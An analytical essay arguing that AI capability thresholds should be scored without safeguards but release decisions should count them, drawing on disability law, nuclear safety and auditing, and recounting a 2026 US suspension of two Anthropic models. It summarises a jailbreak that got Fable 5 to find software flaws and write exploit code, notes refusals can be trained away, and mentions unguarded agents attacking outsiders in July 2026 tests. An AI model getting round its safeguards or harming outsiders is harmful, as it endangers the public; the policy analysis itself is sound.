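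These laws give company frameworks more weight than they had as voluntary promises. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices, still based on its Preparedness Framework, fit California's law and the EU Code. Companies therefore still largely choose which reading to use, although in California a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine.

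The table gives the deciding words for each framework or law.

| Framework or law | Do safeguards count at the threshold? | Do safeguards count at release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Scored both ways: "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" | Yes: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No: tests use a model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" | Yes: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" |
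| Anthropic, 2025 | No: the test is whether "the model's capabilities have surpassed" the threshold | Yes: "we have implemented the ASL-3 Required Safeguards" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No: ability remains a separate subject | Yes, as part of the overall assessment in "Risk Reports" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No: "Inherent Risk Assessment" | Yes: "Residual Risk Assessment" |
| Meta, 2026 | Partly: strictest measures apply if risk is critical "and cannot be mitigated" | Yes: in the Muse Spark report, safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels" |
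| xAI, 2025 | Yes: the threshold is itself a rate of answering | Yes: "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No: "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" | No rule on release |
| California SB 1047, first version (never law) | No: includes abilities that appear only after "fine tuning" | Yes: no release if an "unreasonable risk" remained |
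| EU Code of Practice, final | Mostly no: tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" | Yes: risks must be "acceptable" |
| California SB 53 | Left to the company, which must assess "capabilities" | Yes: the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" |

### Why the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government restricted both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular business that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, it was unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

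The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald based on a copy of the letter. That worry makes sense only if the models were unusually capable. Anthropic did not dispute that they were, and had described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

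Researchers at Amazon prompted the letter by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government that people could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes.

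Anthropic answered the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a rule requiring a model's recall over one such weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

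Anthropic's later testing supported its claim that little had leaked. It reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also reported that experts at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical account that contradicts Anthropic's.

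Even so, a jailbreak that reveals little can be a reason for concern, because it shows that someone got past the safeguards and might get further next time. Officials may have reasoned this way. But this reasoning applies to any model with a known jailbreak, and the government restricted only these two, which differed from the others in how much a more serious jailbreak could release.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages, and relied on safeguards in both. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 lacked the classifiers that Amazon's researchers had got past, so the main protection was the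 list of approved users. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in Fable 5, and public access returned the next day.

The model's ability did not change during those 18 days, and neither side argued that it had. In practice, they disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough and how much a narrow failure should count. Officials cared about the answer because of what the model could do. They treated the two models much as companies do under their own frameworks, where the danger of the underlying model is the reason to control it and the safeguards around it are the reason to permit it.

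They did so without a published standard for either judgement. The president had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, but the suspension was made under separate export-control powers. At a House hearing in July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, so that officials can test each before release.

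## Whether the disability rule fits AI ratings

No published work seems to apply the ADA's rule on corrective measures to AI ratings, so the argument for doing so is new and critics have not yet tested it. Most companies and governments already leave safeguards out when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, apparently without looking to disability law. The closest published work, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), recommends that some thresholds ignore a model's guardrails because virtually all safeguards are still unreliable. Disability law can add practical experience, since American courts have worked under both a rule that counts corrective measures and one that leaves them out.

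### The case for carrying the rule over

The proposal would treat AI models roughly as Congress treated people with impairments. Evaluators would ignore safeguards when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but count them when deciding whether the developer may release it.

The case for applying the rule starts from the premise that a threshold exists to trigger duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds under which a developer may go ahead with a risky activity if the model is below the threshold or has adequate safety measures. Similarly, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a developer can argue that a model below the threshold is unable to help with severe harm. Above the threshold, this "inability argument" no longer justifies release, and the developer has to add safeguards. If an evaluator counts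 refusals when rating a model that could help, the developer can use the inability argument for a model that has the ability.

This premise doesn't hold for every rating. A rating that only tells customers what a chat service would do for them should describe the service with its filters on.

The next premise is that safeguards can fail or be removed. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without its classifiers, training on a few dozen examples can undo its refusals, and Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. The argument requires only that a safeguard that works today might fail or be missing when someone tries to misuse the model.

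The remaining premise is that if working safeguards lower the rating, the duty to keep them lapses. Suppose the threshold is 60, and a model scores 72 without safeguards and 10 with them. An evaluator who counts the safeguards scores the model 10, which is below the threshold, so the developer has no duty to keep them. If the developer drops them, perhaps because they annoy customers, the score rises to 72 and the duty returns. When the developer restores them, the score falls to 10 and the duty lapses again.

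The circle is easier to see in symbols. Let s be 1 when the safeguards are on and 0 when they are off, and let R(s) be the score, so that R(1) = 10 and R(0) = 72. The duty applies when the score used for the rating is at least 60. Take a developer who does only what the rule requires:

- if the rating uses R(s), then s = 1 removes the duty and leads to s = 0, while s = 0 creates the duty and leads to s = 1;
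- if the rating always uses R(0), the duty applies whatever the developer does, and s stays at 1.

Real developers would not switch their filters on and off like this, because they have other reasons to keep them, including their reputation and the threat of lawsuits. But the rule would no longer apply to a model it was written for, so the public would be relying on those other reasons. Congress prevented a similar circular result when it told courts to ignore the benefits of accommodations, such as a deaf worker's interpreter, when deciding whether someone has a disability.

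A regulator could also break the circle by accepting the score of 10 on condition that the developer keeps the safeguards on. That would work, but the condition is itself a duty. The regulator would have no reason to impose it on a model that scores 10 without safeguards, so it would still need to know that this one scores 72 without them. The circle is an argument only against giving credit for safeguards that the developer is free to drop.

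A stronger reason to use the unguarded score is that the weights could be stolen, and this applies even to a developer who would never remove a filter. Developers whose models cross a threshold must usually protect the weights from theft. A developer who relied on the score of 10 could store the model with security suited to a harmless one, and a thief would get a model that scores 72.

These premises support ignoring safeguards when deciding whether a model crosses the capability threshold. Counting them at release has a separate justification, which is that the public will use the model with its safeguards in place. If safeguards counted at neither stage, developers would have to withhold capable models that they could release safely.

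### Objections

People outside an AI company sometimes encounter a less guarded version of its system, so a score for the unguarded version can describe a real danger. In July 2026, agents without their usual safeguards attacked outsiders during tests, with no thief or malicious user involved. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 to selected organisations without the cybersecurity classifiers. A theft or a good jailbreak would make such encounters more common. If the unguarded version always stayed out of reach, one could object decisively that its score describes an imaginary danger, because people can be harmed only by the system they actually use. Justice O'Connor made a similar argument in *Sutton*, where she read the ADA to cover only people whose impairments limit them now.

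The objection is partly right, because the unguarded score can greatly overstate the danger from an ordinary user of the public service. Citing the 72 as a measure of that danger is a mistake. This is a good reason to use the guarded score for the release decision, as the proposal does.

Another worry is that every leading model might cross the threshold, so that the rating no longer distinguished between them. O'Connor raised a similar problem when she contrasted the Act's 43 million disabled Americans with the 160 million who had some health condition. Imagine five models:

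| Model | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 25 |
| B | 68 | 65 |
| C | 72 | 10 |
| D | 85 | 15 |
| E | 97 | 40 |

All five models score above 60 without safeguards, but only B does with them. The guarded scores separate B from the rest because B's safeguards are poor. They also put E, by far the most capable model, in the same group as A. A regulator that used only those scores would let E's developer protect its weights as lightly as A's.

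A threshold that triggers duties does not have to rank models. If all five models could help someone build a weapon, all five developers should have to guard against that. A regulator that wants finer distinctions can add a higher threshold at 80, as OpenAI has "Critical" above "High". It can also vary who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing thresholds specify what developers should do as capability rises but little about who may have access to it, and proposes using the same thresholds to assign tiers of access.

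But the worry that the rule covers too many cases is more serious for AI than it was for the ADA. Coverage under the ADA only lets a worker bring a claim, which the employer may defeat. A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to pay for security and safeguards immediately, and its customers get more false alarms. If the threshold is too low, these measures add little safety.

The best remedy is to move the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines a threshold by how much access to the model would add to a person's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools, and expects thresholds to change as society adapts. A model that once crossed the threshold might later add little to the tools people already have. But regulators should not raise a threshold merely because many models have crossed it, since many models may really be dangerous.

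The proposal might also weaken the incentive to build safeguards, because even an excellent new filter would leave the rating at 72. The developer would still gain permission to release the model, which is probably worth more to a company than a lower rating. But this incentive is only as strong as the release test. Where the developer itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, as under OpenAI's framework, a better filter may bring little extra reward.

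Ignoring safeguards would also encourage developers to remove a dangerous ability instead of hiding it. If a developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data and the model's score without safeguards fell from 72 to 50, its rating would fall too. The lower rating would be right unless someone could easily train the model on that material.

One drawback is that a developer that wants a score below 60 could test its model half-heartedly. Testing can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do, so weak testing can produce a lower score. Disability law doesn't have this problem, because a worker who wants to be covered has reason to show how limiting the condition would be if untreated. An AI rule therefore needs someone other than the developer to check the testing. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies give government agencies access to versions of their models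 without safeguards. When they reviewed practice in early 2025, they found that independent evaluators mostly tested guarded versions, possibly because the evaluators could not get access to unguarded ones. AISI has since tested models with the classifiers off, but outsiders still depend on developers for that access.

Finally, unguarded tests are expensive, and the July incidents showed that they can endanger strangers. Developers also have to guard any helpful-only version they make against theft.

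Two measures would reduce these costs. An evaluator can stop as soon as the score is clearly above the threshold, since a more exact figure would not change which duties apply. A developer could also skip the test by assuming that its model is above the threshold and accepting the duties. Only a developer that wanted to show its model was below the threshold would then need full elicitation, which seems fair because it is asking to be excused from the duties.

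*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises testers to gather a larger sample if the range of uncertainty around a result overlaps the threshold. With a threshold of 60, for example, a score of 57 give or take 5 would call for a larger sample, because the true score could be as high as 62. The paper also recommends setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin before harm becomes severe. Bowen and colleagues would let companies tell the public only whether a model had crossed a threshold, and give the details to a government institute in confidence, so that the results do not help an attacker.

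If an evaluator cannot test a model without endangering outsiders, it should not run the test and can instead treat the model as above the threshold. This would sometimes burden a harmless model, but would be better than running a dangerous test or trusting a score that the safeguards had lowered.

### An exception like the one for eyeglasses

Congress let courts count the benefits of ordinary glasses and contact lenses, which raises the question of whether evaluators should count some AI safeguard at the threshold. Glasses suit an exception because they usually correct vision completely, and anyone can check this with an eye chart. Nobody is trying to break them, and if they do break, their owner can usually replace them.

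A comparable AI safeguard would have to keep the model below the threshold even against a skilled attacker. It would also have to go wherever the weights go, and be so hard to undo that an attacker would gain little from trying. Outsiders would need to be able to check all of this.

No current safeguard both needs an exception and is reliable enough to get one. Classifiers, monitoring and access limits don't qualify because anyone who obtains the model's weights can run it without them. Trained refusals and most current unlearning are too easy to undo. Filtering the training data comes closest, but it doesn't need an exception, because if the filter worked, the model lacks the ability and a test without safeguards will show that.

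Evaluators may even need to add a margin for retraining to a filtered model's unguarded score, rather than make an exception for the filtering. The score would understate the danger if an attacker could restore the missing ability as easily as researchers did in protein models.

The sponsors made the exception because they considered the use of ordinary glasses not significant enough to need protection. An AI exception could instead depend on how severe the harm is. If a regulator set a threshold for help with spam, it could reasonably count a spam filter when rating a model, because an occasional failure would do limited damage. But the same reasoning would be reckless for the thresholds that companies use for biological weapons and major cyberattacks.

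Regulators might still want an exception to reduce the number of models above a threshold. The ADA's exception for glasses reduced the number of people who counted as disabled, but most of those it excluded lost little, because they had only an ordinary vision problem. An exception for models with good classifiers could exclude the most capable models, because companies have the most reason to guard those well.

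### Where the comparison breaks down

The ADA protects the person the court is classifying, while an AI rating protects other people from the system. The Act's direct-threat defence, under which courts do count treatment, is therefore a closer parallel to an AI rating than the mitigating-measures rule is. A critic could reasonably say that the proposal relies on the wrong part of the Act, and that the most relevant part supports counting safeguards.

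The ADA is a direct precedent for counting safeguards when deciding whether to release an AI system. An employer raises the direct-threat defence when deciding whether a particular person can do a particular job safely, which resembles the release decision, where the proposal also counts safeguards. At the threshold, where the proposal ignores safeguards, the ADA is similar only in structure, with a low bar first and a closer examination after it. The ADA doesn't first classify people by how dangerous they would be without treatment, and doing so would invite the prejudice that the Act was meant to prevent.

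The analogy is limited even at release. An employer who wants to exclude a worker must show that the worker poses a significant risk, because the worker has a right to a fair chance at the job. If the same burden applied to AI, a developer could release a model unless someone else proved that it was dangerous. It makes more sense for the developer to show that the safeguards are adequate, since it knows the most about them and profits from the release. The EEOC also forbids employers from requiring workers to use mitigating measures, whereas much of the purpose of an AI threshold is to require safeguards.

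AI safeguards also have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them, whereas nobody tries to defeat a worker's glasses or blood-pressure tablets. A doctor can therefore use past experience to estimate how often a treatment will fail, but an attacker can study an AI safeguard's past failures and look for new ones. The failures also spread, because a jailbreak that one person publishes may work for everyone, while one patient's missed tablet doesn't affect other patients. Past performance is therefore a poorer guide to the future for AI safeguards than for medical treatments, which strengthens the case for ignoring safeguards at the threshold.

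Scaffolding, meaning the tools added to a model, has only a weak counterpart in the ADA. Counting a treatment's side effects makes coverage more likely, much as adding tools to a model makes a high rating more likely. But side effects are unwanted and already affect the worker, while people build scaffolding on purpose, and an evaluator has to consider tools that an attacker might add later. No court considers how a worker would fare on a drug that nobody has prescribed. The ADA therefore doesn't help evaluators decide how much scaffolding, computing and retraining to allow, which is one of the hardest choices in AI testing.

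### Other precedents

The British rule is the closest to the American one. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, someone whose condition is being treated has a disability if the condition would be likely to have a substantial adverse effect without the treatment. The Act makes an exception for poor sight that is "correctable" by glasses or contact lenses. On its wording, this covers people who could wear glasses but don't. At Work Partnership's *Side effects of contact lens correcting double vision* describes a woman who corrected her double vision with a lens that visibly blacked out one eye. An appeal tribunal held that her sight was correctable despite the disfigurement and other side effects.

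A "correctable" test would be a bad model for AI, because a developer could get credit for safeguards it had not installed. But the British Act usefully allows further regulations to exempt other impairments in specified circumstances, which the American exception does not. An AI regulator could begin without exceptions and add one if a safeguard proved reliable enough.

US Social Security counts treatment because it pays benefits to people who cannot work, and treatment may enable them to work. When the Social Security Administration (SSA) assesses symptoms such as pain, it considers how well the person's medication works and its side effects. It can also count treatment that a person is not taking. Under the SSA's *Need to follow prescribed treatment* (1980), people lose their benefits if, without a good reason, they do not follow treatment expected to restore their ability to work. The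 SSA's *SSR 18-3p* (2018) gives the example of an amputee who has stopped wearing a prescribed artificial leg. Good reasons include being unable to afford the treatment and facing a high risk of death from surgery.

The Supreme Court considered the ADA and Social Security disability law together in *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems Corp.*, a month before *Sutton*. LSU Law's *Reconciling Social Security Disability Insurance with ADA* reports that the Court found no inherent conflict between them. FindLaw's *U.S. Supreme Court Reinstates ADA Case Despite Plaintiff's Prior Assertion* explains that Social Security does not take reasonable accommodation into account. A woman could therefore truthfully say she was unable to work when applying for benefits, and say under the ADA that she could do her job with an accommodation. Two laws can both use the word "disability" and still require assessing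 a person under different conditions.

Social Security is a reasonable precedent for counting safeguards at release, because the release decision depends on what the system will do in use. But that decision should count only safeguards that are in place. Treating people on benefits as cured when they refuse treatment mainly harms those people, whereas the public would bear the harm if a regulator treated an unguarded model as guarded. For the same reason, being unable to afford a safeguard should not excuse a developer from having one.

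Nuclear safety offers a precedent that is about danger to other people from the start. The US Department of Energy's standard for analysing accidents at nuclear facilities other than reactors, such as waste stores, requires an "unmitigated" analysis first (DOE, 2014). Analysts must assume that ventilation filters and fire suppression do not work, that no operator steps in, and that rules against storing flammable material have no effect. If the resulting harm is above set limits, the facility needs safety controls. Analysts then repeat the analysis with those controls working to see whether they are good enough.

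The calculation of how much breathable radioactive material escapes is a simple product:

release = material at risk × share affected × share made airborne × share small enough to inhale × share that leaks out.

Suppose a fire affects all 1,000 grams of material in a room and makes 0.1% of it airborne, and half of the airborne material is small enough to inhale. That is 0.5 grams. If the building's filters let through one part in a thousand, only 0.0005 grams would escape. But the filters count only in the second analysis. The unmitigated analysis sets the last factor at 1, so it uses 0.5 grams to determine whether the facility needs controls.

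DOE also recognises the circularity. It warns that counting a rule on flammable material in the first analysis would "circumvent the control selection process", which is how a facility decides what controls it needs. Analysts need not calculate the exact unmitigated harm if it is clearly far above the limit, which is the same shortcut suggested above for AI tests.

The unmitigated analysis does count some protections. Analysts may rely on a container that would survive being dropped, or on a limit on how much radioactive material the facility holds, but the facility must then protect any feature the analysis depends on. If analysts assume that a barrier will survive a fire, the facility must maintain that barrier as part of the required design. Filtering training data is similar to limiting radioactive material, since it reduces what could escape. An evaluator could count it in the same way,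 but require the developer to keep the dangerous data from anyone who might use it to retrain the model. The ADA has no comparable rule.

DOE (2026) explains that the 2014 version drew on more than 20 years of using an earlier one and was partly meant to clarify the unmitigated and mitigated evaluations. This precedent fits AI thresholds better than the ADA does, but it has one serious gap. Analysts may leave out an accident that would take many unlikely human errors with no motive behind them. They must consider a wide range of motives for those errors, but only "short of intent to cause harm". That intent is the central case in AI misuse, and a container's ability to survive a fall is little evidence that a safeguard can withstand a determined attacker.

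Auditing deals with deliberate deception more directly. Auditors distinguish inherent risk, the chance of a serious error in a company's accounts before considering its controls, from control risk, the chance that the controls will miss the error. Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020), auditors use inherent risk to decide which parts of the accounts need attention, and they consider fraud as well as honest mistakes. *AS 1101* (2010), from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, draws the same distinction and adds that the higher the risk of a serious error, the more evidence auditors need from their own checks.

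Auditors give no credit for controls they have not tested. If an auditor does not plan to test them, the FRC requires the overall risk to stay at the level of the inherent risk. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that such auditors assume there are no controls. As a rough illustration, suppose the inherent risk of an error is 80% and the controls would miss a quarter of errors. The risk after controls would be 20%, but an auditor who had not tested the controls would still have to use 80%.

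This rule is useful for the release decision. For the comparable decision, the ADA lets courts count treatment but gives little guidance on how to test whether it works. A developer, like a company's managers, runs its own controls and benefits if others believe they work. An evaluator who has not tried to defeat a classifier should therefore assess the system as if the classifier were switched off.
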